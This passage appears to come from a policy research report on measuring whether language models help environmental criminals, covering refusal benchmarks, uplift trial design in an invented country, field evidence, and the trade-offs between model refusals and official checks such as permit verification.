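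Building a benchmark from court cases, as Wang and colleagues did, means researchers don't have to think of every harm in advance. But the benchmark will contain few examples of offences that the authorities seldom prosecute. A collection of English judgments, for instance, would underrepresent fly-tipping and might contain no landfill tax fraud.

Most models refused or redirected nearly all of Tong and colleagues' openly harmful requests, which suggests that general safety training already covers the obvious cases, even without a category for them. Less obvious cases are more likely to go unexamined. Wang and colleagues suspect that training data contain too much about violent and sensational crimes. Roberts explains the gap between tigers and orchids in a similar way, but neither study tested its explanation.

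### Why none of these tests measures uplift

A refusal test measures whether a model helps with improper requests, but uplift depends on what the offender can do with the answers. Suppose an offender makes 100 improper requests and the model helps with 40. Thirty of the answers repeat what he could have found with a search engine or learned from an associate, and six are too vague or inaccurate to use. The other four are new and correct, but only one concerns the step that limits his crime. In this invented example, the model fails the refusal test on 40% of requests, but only one answer makes a difference.

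Tests can also understate the risk. A model that refuses 98 of 100 requests would score very well, but the two it answers might be the ones that remove a bottleneck.

None of the three benchmark studies checked whether harmful answers would have worked. Wang and colleagues' human experts, for example, judged whether an answer contained help, but not whether the help was correct or hard to find elsewhere. An answer that confidently described a made-up customs rule would receive the same score as one that explained a real rule, even though a smuggler who relied on the made-up rule might get caught.

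Refusal tests are better at ruling out uplift than at establishing it. If every model an offender could use refused a certain kind of request, none of them could help him with it directly. Existing results are far from showing such consistent refusal. In the Chinese tests, the share of safe answers ranged from 15% to 83%, and an offender can choose the model that refuses least often, although that model may also be one of the less capable. To estimate the risk, an assessor would need to know how useful the best available answer is, which an average refusal rate does not measure.

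Of the six combinations of crime and task rated "medium" in the previous section, the studies report separate scores only for information about little-known wildlife. They report none for waste descriptions, timber papers or a polluter's explanations to a regulator. The three benchmarks also score single answers, so they do not measure what an AI agent could do by working through a whole set of records.

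Much of this office work is the same for honest and dishonest users, so a model could help a timber launderer prepare consistent invoices without failing a refusal test. An uplift study could measure this help.

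## How to design an uplift study for environmental crime

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful published uplift study to adapt. This laboratory trial tested whether language models help people with little laboratory experience do the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Much of its method would work for permits and waste records, and a new study could avoid some of its difficulties.

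### The trial to adapt

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks, which ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells and producing a harmless virus. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions. They blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet group, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

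The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. It was 5.2% in the model group and 6.6% in the internet group, a difference well within the range of chance.

The secondary results were more favourable to the models. The model group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so the models may have slightly reduced people's chance of success or more than doubled it.

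The range is so wide because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. At the internet group's success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, which are part of the real problem.

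Newer models might produce a different result. Companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, according to one of its co-authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that the models in the trial frequently gave participants incorrect advice. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and method, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones. Incorrect advice therefore held novices back, as well as a lack of practical skill. Better advice might help more of them finish, but testing this would require another trial.

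### Two studies of desk work

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of roughly 3.5. Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets of tasks. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that had expert results.

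The two studies took place at about the same time and used several of the same models, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the tasks. Growing cells takes practice and manual skill, whereas Zhang and colleagues' participants did all their work at a desk. Permit applications and pollution reports are also desk work, so models may help more with them than they did in the laboratory.

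A larger trial outside biology had similar results. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues had 573 consultants attempt data science tasks outside their expertise. Those with access to ChatGPT scored higher on all three tasks, though not as high as professional data scientists. Afterwards, they were no better at answering technical questions without it. If the same is true of permit work, a novice offender would keep the advantage only while he had access to a model.

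### Who takes part

Novices are the closest match for the newcomers who might enter the trade in rare plants and insects, but "novice" needs a definition. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied 527 people who planned imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set a maximum level of knowledge for each field, and a minimum for every field except nuclear weapons. They invited more than 7,000 people to find enough who qualified. For a permit study, a suitable novice might have sent parcels abroad but never applied for an export permit.

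Compliance staff can stand in for employees of licensed businesses. Their time is expensive, so each of them could complete two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order. Comparing each person's two results removes differences in skill between participants, so the study needs fewer of them.

Former investigators are too few and too knowledgeable to represent typical offenders. They would be more useful for designing realistic tasks, and their unaided attempts would show how well an expert can do.

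Volunteers in an uplift study don't have an offender's motives. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running uplift studies, and the specialists raised this problem among others. A bonus for good work makes volunteers try harder, but it also gives people in the internet group a reason to secretly use a chatbot.

Participants also differ in how well they use AI. In the biology trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of general training in using language models before dividing them into groups. A permit study should do the same and record how much each person has already used AI.

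### What each group can use, and for how long

The basic study compares people who have only the internet with people who also have a model. For environmental crime, a third group should have the internet and an hour with a customs broker or permit consultant, because many offenders can already pay for such help. If this group does as well as the model users, the model mainly makes advice cheaper.

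Researchers should also give an AI agent the same instructions and let it do the task alone. This costs little, and Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who used them. An offender who accepted the agent's work unchanged might therefore do better than the average participant.

Hong and colleagues used models without the usual safety filters, so they measured what the models could do rather than what the public could get from them. This matters less for permit work, because a lawful application shouldn't trigger a refusal. But a model might refuse to help an offender who reveals his purpose, and he would then gain less than the study suggests.

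A working day is probably long enough for participants to complete one application. Researchers should save each participant's draft every hour, because those without a model may catch up by the end of the day. If they do, the model has saved time without making success more likely. The time saved could matter to a company with hundreds of shipments, but would hardly matter to someone posting a single parcel of beetles.

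### Lawful tasks in place of crimes

The comparison of abilities and bottlenecks earlier found six places where a model might help noticeably. Each has a lawful proxy task.

| Step of the crime | Lawful proxy task | What the task leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules for little-known species | Work out which permits a collection of invented plants needs | Finding the plants and a buyer |
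| Describing waste for a landfill or port | Classify a mixed load of invented waste correctly | Getting the load past an inspection |
| Preparing timber papers for a foreign official | Assemble consistent records for a lawful shipment | Obtaining the timber and approval to harvest it |
| Explaining a suspicious measurement | Explain a strange reading from a sensor that really was faulty | The regulator's own measurements |
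| Finding which incidents broke a permit | List the incidents that an operator must report | The decision to hide them |
| Reporting with fewer staff | Prepare a month of accurate reports with an AI agent | Employees who might object |

Enforcement records are a good source of realistic details. Yang and colleagues based their benchmark on such records and had practitioners review it. Designers of an uplift study could use similar material to learn which parts of a record inspectors check.

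Paperwork suits this kind of experiment because participants produce the same kind of document that inspectors review at work. Hundreds of people can complete the same form, and doing it well harms no one.

Physical steps are much harder to imitate. Hong and colleagues could use a harmless virus because making it takes many of the same skills as making a dangerous one, but looking after a pet canary doesn't test whether a volunteer could catch a wild parrot or keep it alive in a crate. Experiments with wild animals would be cruel, and experiments with illegal waste would pollute. A study probably loses little by leaving these steps out, since a language model can give almost no help with them.

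Researchers cannot test bribery this way either. Whether an official takes a bribe depends on his trust in the person offering it and his fear of prison, and an actor playing the official would have no such fear. Offering bribes to real officials would be a crime.

Even for paperwork, a lawful task is an imperfect substitute for a criminal one. Both require understanding the rules and keeping a set of documents consistent, but an offender also has to make a false account fit the evidence, and a model could be better or worse at helping with that than with the lawful task. Asking volunteers to write convincing false applications would be more realistic, but the best applications could serve as templates for real fraud.

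### Blind grading and outcomes

Real inspectors should grade the work without knowing which participants used a model. In Gupta and colleagues' study, two technical experts and two experts in how attackers operate scored each plan, and another expert joined if two scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale. For a permit application, two inspectors and a third to settle disagreements would be enough.

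Inspectors may be able to tell from the answers which applicants had a model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, answers from people with models were on average 38 words longer and contained more step-by-step lists. A form with short fields and word limits would remove some of these clues. After grading, the inspectors should guess which applicants had a model. If they are right much more than half the time, their expectations about AI may have affected the scores they gave.

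Researchers need to choose one main outcome before they start, preferably the share of applications that are correct in every essential respect. They should also record partial progress, time taken, mistakes and how many people give up.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies, a view reached after trying out the study procedure on volunteers. Detailed observation is the best use of a small pilot, but a full study should also test whether the difference between groups could be due to chance.

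Gupta and colleagues set a demanding standard for material uplift in advance. An improvement had to be statistically significant, equal at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appear both when people planned with the model from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard, although experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the field. If the researchers had judged only the quality of that instruction, they would have found cause for concern in all four fields.

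### A worked example

Suppose the study is set in Talmere, an invented country with 30 invented species and its own permit rules. Each participant plays a licensed trader who wants to export 12 captive-bred birds, 20 nursery-grown plants and an antique carving. Talmere bans trade in some species, sets yearly quotas for others and makes exceptions for certain antiques and captive-bred animals. Two of the plants cannot legally be exported, so a correct application leaves them out.

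The rules are spread across an 80-page mock government website, partly in a foreign language. A short rulebook would be simpler but might hide the effect of using a model. In the one set of tasks where Zhang and colleagues' model users did no better than the others, the researchers had given participants the key scientific paper. Participants therefore didn't have to search for it, and a model might have helped most with that search.

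If the study is set in an invented country, nothing that participants produce is of use to a real trafficker, and no model can have memorised the answers. But models have already learned a good deal about real permit rules, so the study could understate how much they help. Researchers could check this with a smaller test on the real rules for an ordinary legal product.

Inspectors from real permit offices learn Talmere's rules and practise on sample applications. They then check 20 facts in each application, five of which are essential:

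- the legal category of each species
- the type of permit
- the remaining quota
- the evidence of captive breeding
- the omission of the two banned plants.

An application succeeds only if all five are right. The inspectors also record whether they would have approved it on an ordinary day at work. If two inspectors grade each of 160 applications and spend half an hour on each, the grading takes 160 hours in total.

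### How many people it takes

The number of participants depends mainly on how large an effect the study needs to detect. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one of the expected size. If *p*₁ is the success rate without the model and *p*₂ the rate with it, the number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

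The constant 7.85 comes from the two chosen probabilities. For a rise from 20% to 40%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04, or about 80 people per group. Halving the difference requires more than three times as many people.

| Success without and with the model | People per group at 5% significance | People per group at 0.5% significance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 80 | 130 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 | 490 |
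| 5% and 10% | 430 | 730 |

The last column uses the stricter standard that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends for new claims about the effects of AI. A first uplift study of environmental crime would make such a claim, so 130 people per group is a safer target than 80. Adding a third group with a broker would require another 130 people.

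Many existing studies are smaller than this. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each of two groups and a baseline success rate of 20%, a study could reliably detect an increase only if the rate rose to at least about 44%.

In the last row of the table, few people succeed even with help, which is the problem Hong and colleagues ran into. A pilot can reveal this in advance, but only if it is large enough. If 4 of 20 people succeed in a pilot, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 42%. If 10 of 50 succeed, the range narrows to 11% to 33%.

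Dropouts and cheating also increase the number of participants needed. In the biology trial, 16% of participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. The same loss in Talmere would reduce success rates of 20% and 40% to about 17% and 34%, and the study would need about 100 people per group rather than 80. If nobody left but a quarter of the internet group secretly used a model and gained as much from it as the model group did, the internet group's success rate would rise from 20% to 25%. Detecting the smaller difference would take about 150 people per group.

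### From one task to a whole crime

Suppose the study has 80 people in each group, and 16 succeed with the internet alone while 32 succeed with a model. The success rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 to 34 percentage points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger than 20 points.

This result can be applied to the earlier example of a five-step illegal sale, in which the documents step succeeded 80% of the time and the whole sale 13.6% of the time. Suppose the seller pays a broker, who obtains documents 75% of the time, and also applies for them himself, which works 20% of the time. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.25 × 0.80), or 80%. With a model, his own application works 40% of the time, so the chance of obtaining documents rises to 1 − (0.25 × 0.60), or 85%.

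The success rate of the whole sale then rises from 13.6% to 14.5%, so a model that doubled success in the experiment increases completed sales by only about 6%. Using the ends of the confidence interval, and keeping the internet group at 20%, gives an increase of 2% to 11%. If the seller was already selling every animal he could get, sales would not rise at all.

For a newcomer without a broker, the same result doubles the chance of completing a sale, from 3.4% to 6.8%, because his documents depend entirely on his own application. He still fails more than nine times out of ten, but there could be many people like him. The study should therefore report separate estimates for newcomers and established sellers.

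These calculations assume that an offender with a false application would gain as much as a volunteer with an honest one. They also require success rates for steps the study did not test. Experts could estimate those rates before seeing the results, to avoid being influenced by them. In a similar exercise for biology, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial found a fivefold uplift. As in the calculations above, they expected a large effect in the laboratory to correspond to a smaller one in the world.

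### How the study can go wrong

A weak baseline makes a model look more useful than it is. In the Talmere study, a sign of this would be that people who spent an hour with a broker did as well as the model users, while those with only the internet did far worse. If the internet group uses AI, the model will look less useful than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants may turn to a chatbot after hours or share information with each other. In Hong and colleagues' exit survey, only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI, but others may not have admitted it. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest an amnesty at the end, when people can admit to cheating without losing their pay. A supervised one-day study would leave fewer opportunities to cheat.

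If the task is too easy, nearly everyone succeeds, which leaves little room for improvement. The model could therefore be useful even if success rates were 92% without it and 95% with it. If the task is too hard, both groups score near zero. In either case, the researchers should return to the pilot.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that fluent or lengthy writing can raise scores without any improvement in ability. If this happened in Talmere, model users would receive higher overall marks but make just as many factual mistakes. Researchers can test for this by slipping in a few applications of their own, some well written but inaccurate and others clumsily written but accurate. If inspectors prefer the well-written ones, their overall marks are a poor measure of accuracy.

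That finding would still matter, because if real inspectors approve well-written but incorrect applications at work, polished writing is part of the help a model gives an offender. The inspectors should therefore record both the facts and the decision they would have made.

The models tested may be out of date by the time the results appear. Hong and colleagues' trial took four people more than a year and cost 1.9 million dollars. A one-day study without a laboratory should be much quicker and cheaper, but ethical review, recruitment and grading could still take months. Before publishing, the researchers should have a newer agent attempt the same application alone. If it does much better than the one they tested, their estimate of uplift is probably too low for current models. The METR article proposes running large trials about twice a year and using cheaper tests in between.

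A model can also change during a study. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests. Participants in the first week may therefore have used a different tool from those in the last week. The best protection is an agreement with the AI company to keep one version available throughout.

Finally, readers may apply the result too broadly. Success with Talmere's export permits is not evidence about landfill descriptions or pollution reports. A careful summary would give the confidence interval and state that, among adults with no permit experience, one day's access to a named model raised the share of correct applications from 20% with the internet alone to 40%. A null result is also limited, since a model that fails to help with one way of committing a crime may still help with another.

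### Ethics, law and publication

An independent ethics committee should approve the study before anyone takes part. Participants need to know that the research is about AI misuse, even though their own task is lawful, and they must be able to withdraw without losing pay for time already spent. Their conversations with the model may contain personal information, so the researchers should remove names and limit who can read the transcripts.

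Hong and colleagues also had an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. Two funders each had a representative on the board but no authority over the study's design. A comparable board for an environmental crime study might include a permit officer, a wildlife or waste investigator, a criminal lawyer and a conservation scientist. If an AI company pays for the work, the contract should guarantee the researchers' right to publish whatever they find.

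The researchers need legal advice before they build the tasks. In some countries, copying an official form or seal could be an offence even in an experiment, so Talmere's documents should not resemble those of any real state. Serving inspectors will probably need their employers' permission to take part, and former investigators may still be bound by confidentiality. A lawyer should also advise on what to do if a participant admits to a real crime.

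Nobody in the study should contact real sellers. A message could alert a suspect or interfere with a police investigation, and buying even one animal would fund the trade and might be illegal. The survey of online primate sales did contact sellers because it measured a real market, but an uplift study can use invented adverts and actors. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging and barred participants from posting on forums, which would be sensible here too. AI agents need the same restrictions, because an agent with open internet access might write to a real trader or permit office without being asked.

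Publishing an uplift study requires a compromise between withholding details that could enable misuse and disclosing enough for readers to judge the results. Zhang and colleagues reported overall results but left out operational details that could help someone misuse biology. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that AI companies often do not report whether participants had a day or a week for a task.

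For a study like the one in Talmere, researchers can safely publish the design, the number of participants, the model versions, the success rates and the statistical code. They should withhold the most effective prompts and the full transcripts. They should also keep the exact tasks private so that future models do not learn the answers from the internet. Other researchers can then reuse the tasks under an agreement.

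The most sensitive finding could be a list of the mistakes that inspectors failed to notice. Permit offices need that list to improve their checks, but offenders could use it to learn which false statements are likely to pass. The researchers should give it to the agencies privately and publish only how often inspectors missed a mistake.

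## How to gather field evidence and decide on safeguards

Researchers need evidence from real cases to learn whether offenders use language models, which steps they use them for, what they would have done otherwise, and how many people commit a crime only because a model made it look manageable. An uplift study cannot answer these questions because it measures what volunteers achieve with a model.

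### Court files and seizures

Court files are detailed and often public. The US Department of Justice's *Environmental Crimes Bulletin* (2026), for example, lists prosecutions with their docket numbers, so researchers can look up the files. They could then code the cases by recording the same facts about each one on a standard form.

Language models can do much of this work. *AI-assisted data extraction helps uncover spatiotemporal patterns and socioeconomic drivers* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied crimes involving sea turtles in China. A keyword search found 584 court verdicts, of which 247 remained after removing 167 duplicates, 43 burglary cases and 127 verdicts where "sea turtle" was only part of a place name or nickname. One researcher extracted 25 facts from each verdict by hand, including the species, the route and whether the crime took place online. Another used the language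 model DeepSeek-R1 to extract the same facts.

After removing 21 unsuitable or overlapping verdicts, Fu and colleagues found that the model was right 99.38% of the time and the researcher 99.20%. They checked the original verdict only when the two disagreed, so they would have missed any mistake that both made. The model read one verdict at a time, and only the researcher noticed that 14 verdicts overlapped with others. Seven of the model's 35 errors were made-up facts.

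None of the 25 facts concerned offenders' use of AI. A field for it would be easy to add, but a blank could mean that the offender used no model or that nobody checked, so the form should distinguish "no" from "not examined". It should also record which step the model helped with and how investigators know, for instance from a chat log or a confession.

Even a very accurate model could be misleading about something so rare. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 verdicts mention an offender using AI, and that the model wrongly flags 0.6% of the others. It would flag about 60 verdicts by mistake, more than the number of real cases. A person would need to read all of the roughly 110 flagged verdicts, which is still far less work than reading 10,000.

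Seizure records are less useful for this purpose because they mainly describe the goods. *Dataset of seized wildlife and their intended uses* draws on three large databases, run by TRAFFIC, CITES and the US Fish and Wildlife Service. These databases can show a shift towards little-known species, which would be consistent with newcomers learning about them from a model but could have many other causes. *Evaluating the reliability of media reports for gathering information* explains that researchers frequently rely on news reports because official records are often hard to obtain. News reports would probably exaggerate the role of AI, since a smuggling case is more newsworthy if it involves a chatbot.

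### Asking investigators, offenders and inspectors

Investigators know about methods that never come up in court. A survey should ask them whether offenders used AI in their last ten closed cases, not whether they have ever seen an offender use it. If it asks the second question, one memorable case could lead a whole department to answer yes. Investigators who have had such a case may also be more likely to reply. Parr and Hess's survey of the waste industry had the same problem.

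Offenders are the only people who can say what they would have done without a model. Interviewers should first ask them to describe each step of the crime and who or what helped with it, and only then mention AI. Some may blame a chatbot to seem less responsible, and others may hide their use of one for fear of further charges, so researchers should compare their accounts with the case evidence where possible.

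Permit inspectors could pick 1,000 permits at random each year and ask the offices that supposedly issued them to confirm the details. This would be better than keeping records of suspect documents, which would mostly contain bad forgeries because good ones do not arouse suspicion. Fluent writing is not evidence of fraud, because honest traders also use language models. If the share of false permits rose, inspectors could look at which kinds had become more common. An increase in forged supporting letters would fit the idea that models were helping, whereas an increase in genuine permits from corrupt officials would not.

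### What AI companies can see

AI companies hold the most direct evidence of how people use their models, but reading customers' conversations would invade their privacy. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to address this problem. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups that come from too few accounts. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, it assigned 94% to the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

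For safety investigations, Anthropic keeps the small groups of conversations and can trace them to individual accounts. Before the 2024 US elections, it used Claude to pick out conversations about politics and voting, then ran Clio on them. Staff reviewed the results and removed some accounts. The company could do the same with conversations about wildlife permits, waste descriptions and discharge limits.

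Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, establish what a user intends or show what happens after the conversation. It is also poor at finding rare behaviour, and environmental crime is probably rare among millions of conversations. The published results exclude business customers, so they would miss many of the licensed companies that might use a model to hide pollution.

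A single company may see only part of what an offender does with AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse its models may use other companies' models for different parts of an operation.

Companies also publish reports on misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse, but not environmental crime. It presents its cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical, so it might leave out a case such as a parrot seller with a forged permit. Anthropic also takes leads from outside partners, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page, so environmental agencies could ask it to investigate particular accounts or methods.

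Police can request conversations from AI companies, but seldom do. OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026. These figures cover all types of crime. Stanford CIS (2026), a law and technology centre, calls the number of demands "shockingly minuscule" for a company with so many users. TechSpot reports that police often find the conversations on a suspect's phone instead. If they do not search the phone, or the suspect has deleted the chats, they may not find out that a model wrote a permit application, because the finished document may contain no trace of it.

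### Why the number of cases can mislead

A rise in recorded AI use may only mean that investigators are looking for it more often. Suppose police catch 500 wildlife traffickers a year, 100 of whom used a language model. In the first year, police search the phones of 100 traffickers chosen at random and find 20 users. In the second year, they search the phones of 300 and find 60. Recorded cases have tripled, but AI use was equally common among traffickers in both years. The share of searched phones that contain evidence of AI use is 20% each year, so agencies should publish that share along with the number of cases.

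The turtle verdicts could mislead in a similar way. Of 241 cases, 84 were from 2019 and only one was from 2021 and 2022 combined. Fu and colleagues attribute the rise partly to stricter enforcement from 2017, and the fall to the pandemic and new restrictions on wildlife consumption. If a popular chatbot had appeared in 2018, people could easily have blamed it for the increase.

Researchers can try to correct for differences in enforcement. *Dissecting the Illegal Ivory Trade* treats two things as separate unknowns: the share of shipments a country seizes and the share of those seizures it reports. It uses differences in countries' ability to make and report seizures to estimate each country's illegal trade relative to the others. A study of AI use could similarly adjust for how many phones each agency searches and whether it has digital forensic staff.

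Studying only offenders who were caught can also hide uplift. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 offenders use a model and that it cuts their chance of being caught from 5% to 2.5%. Police would catch 50 of them and 400 of the others. Only 11% of the people caught would have used a model, compared with 20% of all offenders, so the study would underestimate use because the model helped users avoid being caught. It could instead overestimate use if most users were careless novices, who may be easier to catch.

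Fraud statistics show how hard it is to count AI use even when victims come forward. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded 22,364 complaints related to AI, about 2% of the total. According to Shadow AI Watch, the bureau identified them from keywords and victims' statements, and acknowledged that the real number could be higher. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams involved AI. Many of the other scams may not have used AI, although the article infers that most victims failed to recognise it. Environmental crimes often have no victim who would file a complaint.

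### Combining the evidence

Before collecting data, an assessor should decide what would count as a high result. In an experiment, the criterion could be that the whole confidence interval for the increase in completed crimes lies above the chosen threshold. For field evidence, it could be that in at least 5% of the cases investigators checked, a model helped with a limiting step and the offender had no ready alternative.

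| Experiment | Field evidence | Likely explanation | Proportionate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Models add little, and offenders seldom depend on them | Keep general safeguards and repeat a cheap test when models improve |
| High | Low | Offenders have not caught up, or investigators are missing their use of AI | Add legal warnings, verify more permits and search more phones |
| Low | High | The experiment tested the wrong task or an outdated model | Interview offenders and test the task they describe before adding refusals |
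| High | High | Models help with a step that limits the crime | Refuse that kind of help, ban repeat offenders' accounts and strengthen the official check that the help defeats |

Some results will not fit the table. In the Talmere example, a model increased completed sales by between 2% and 11% for a seller with a broker, which would be inconclusive if the threshold were 5%. The assessor could then pay for a larger study or consider whether acting too late would be worse than acting unnecessarily. Acting too late would be worse for a tortoise species with 200 survivors, but waiting another year would do little harm to a common songbird.

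The lack of an experiment is also not evidence that uplift is low. Until someone runs one, the most sensible measures are those that would be worth taking even if language models provided no uplift.

### Comparing safeguards

The ratings in this table are judgements, because no study has compared these measures directly.

| Measure | Main cost | Likely effect on crime | Works if the offender uses another model or none |
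|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in models | Honest users lose help | Small, since offenders can rephrase or go elsewhere | No |
| Legal warnings in models | Slightly longer answers | Prevents some accidental offences | No |
| Better coverage of neglected species | Experts' time to compile and update information | Moderate for rare plants, insects and reptiles | Partly, if platforms use the same information |
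| Platform moderation | Staff, software and wrongly deleted adverts | Moderate, because sellers can return | Yes |
| Permits verified at source | Shared databases and agreement between countries | Large against forgery, none against corrupt approval | Yes |
| More inspection | Officers, laboratories and delays to trade | Large where inspectors can act on what they find | Yes |

Legal warnings have little downside, but models' safeguards are weakest for some little-known species, such as orchids and tarantulas. Developers could strengthen these safeguards by having models check the official CITES lists instead of relying on memory. The model would still need to identify the species correctly and check national law, which the lists do not cover.

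Covering more species is harder for systems that recognise images. eBay has built three such models, each for a different wildlife product, and Grange reports that one of them has led to hundreds of removals. At that pace of development, most trafficked species would remain uncovered for a long time. People can fill some of the gaps. Volunteers working with the Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online have found tens of thousands of suspicious listings, along with hundreds of new search terms and evasion tactics, which the coalition uses to train its software.

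Verifying a permit at source means checking it against the records of the office that issued it. A customs officer enters the permit number and sees the species, the quantity, the exporter and whether the permit has already been used. This check exposes a forged or altered permit, however well a language model has written it. It would be especially useful for foreign timber papers. But it would not have caught the Solomon Islands' permits for captive-bred birds, because the issuing office's permits were real and only the claim that the birds were bred in captivity was false.

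Tracking the goods can close part of that gap. United for Wildlife describes a platform that tracks products from catch to consumer with tags, GPS and a shared digital record. Companies are extending this approach to timber. However, a tag shows only where the tag itself has been, and an offender may be able to attach it to the wrong log.

Inspectors can test the goods directly. GI-TOC describes how Brazil's federal police compare the chemistry of seized gold with samples from legal and illegal mining areas. Inspection is expensive, though, and GI-TOC points out that better coordination between agencies and data-sharing agreements can sometimes achieve more in the short term than new technology.

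The official checks have a clear advantage over refusals because they work against offenders who use any model, a human forger or no help at all. Refusals are faster to introduce, since an AI company can change a model's behaviour in weeks, whereas connecting the permit databases of more than 180 countries could take many years.

### The cost of refusing too much

People who fight environmental crime ask many of the same questions as people who commit it. For example, analysts using GI-TOC's system for finding wildlife adverts enter species names, places and sales terms, which AI agents turn into search queries in several languages. A language model then classifies each page as a wildlife advert or not, and analysts check the results. A model that refused to write search terms for protected species would disrupt this work.

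A customs officer might ask which protected species look like ones that are legal to trade, and a factory manager might ask which discharges would violate the factory's permit. A trader in farmed orchids needs to know when an export requires a permit, and a model's refusal to explain the paperwork could lead to more offences.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Filters also make mistakes outside this gray zone. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's filters had wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

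Because honest users greatly outnumber offenders, a small error rate can affect many honest people. Suppose a model receives a million requests a month about environmental permits, and 1,000 come from offenders. A filter that blocks 90% of offenders' requests and 2% of honest ones would stop 900 requests from offenders and about 20,000 from honest users, or about 22 honest requests for each one from an offender. Both groups could try again with another model, which reduces both the filter's benefit and its harm to honest users.

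Developers could give approved agencies a less restricted model. This would help a customs service, but small organisations might struggle to qualify. EcoScan AI, a Ghanaian project described by GI-TOC, collects anonymous reports of environmental crime through WhatsApp and has trained more than 20 young people to check them. An approval process designed for police forces could easily exclude it.

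A fairer way to limit the damage is to base refusals on what the user asks the model to do, not on the topic. A model can explain how captive-breeding permits work but refuse to invent breeding records for birds that the user has said are wild. Tests should pair each improper request with a similar lawful one and measure how often the model helps with the first and refuses the second.

### General or specific safeguards?

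The case for leaving environmental crime to general safeguards is that many of the relevant acts are familiar forms of misuse. Forging a permit is document fraud, and inventing a laboratory result is fabrication, whether the subject is timber or medicine. Most models already refuse openly harmful environmental requests. Separate rules for each kind of crime would take a lot of work to maintain and would probably lead models to refuse more legitimate requests. Developers also have limited safety staff, who may be more useful working on biological weapons or cyber attacks, where a single success could kill many people or cause enormous losses.

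The case for specific safeguards is that general ones depend on recognising harm, and environmental harm is often hard to recognise. A request for help selling an orchid looks harmless unless the model knows that the species is protected. The loss may also be permanent if collectors take the last wild plants. And a company whose monitoring has no category for environmental crime is less likely to notice a pattern of misuse.

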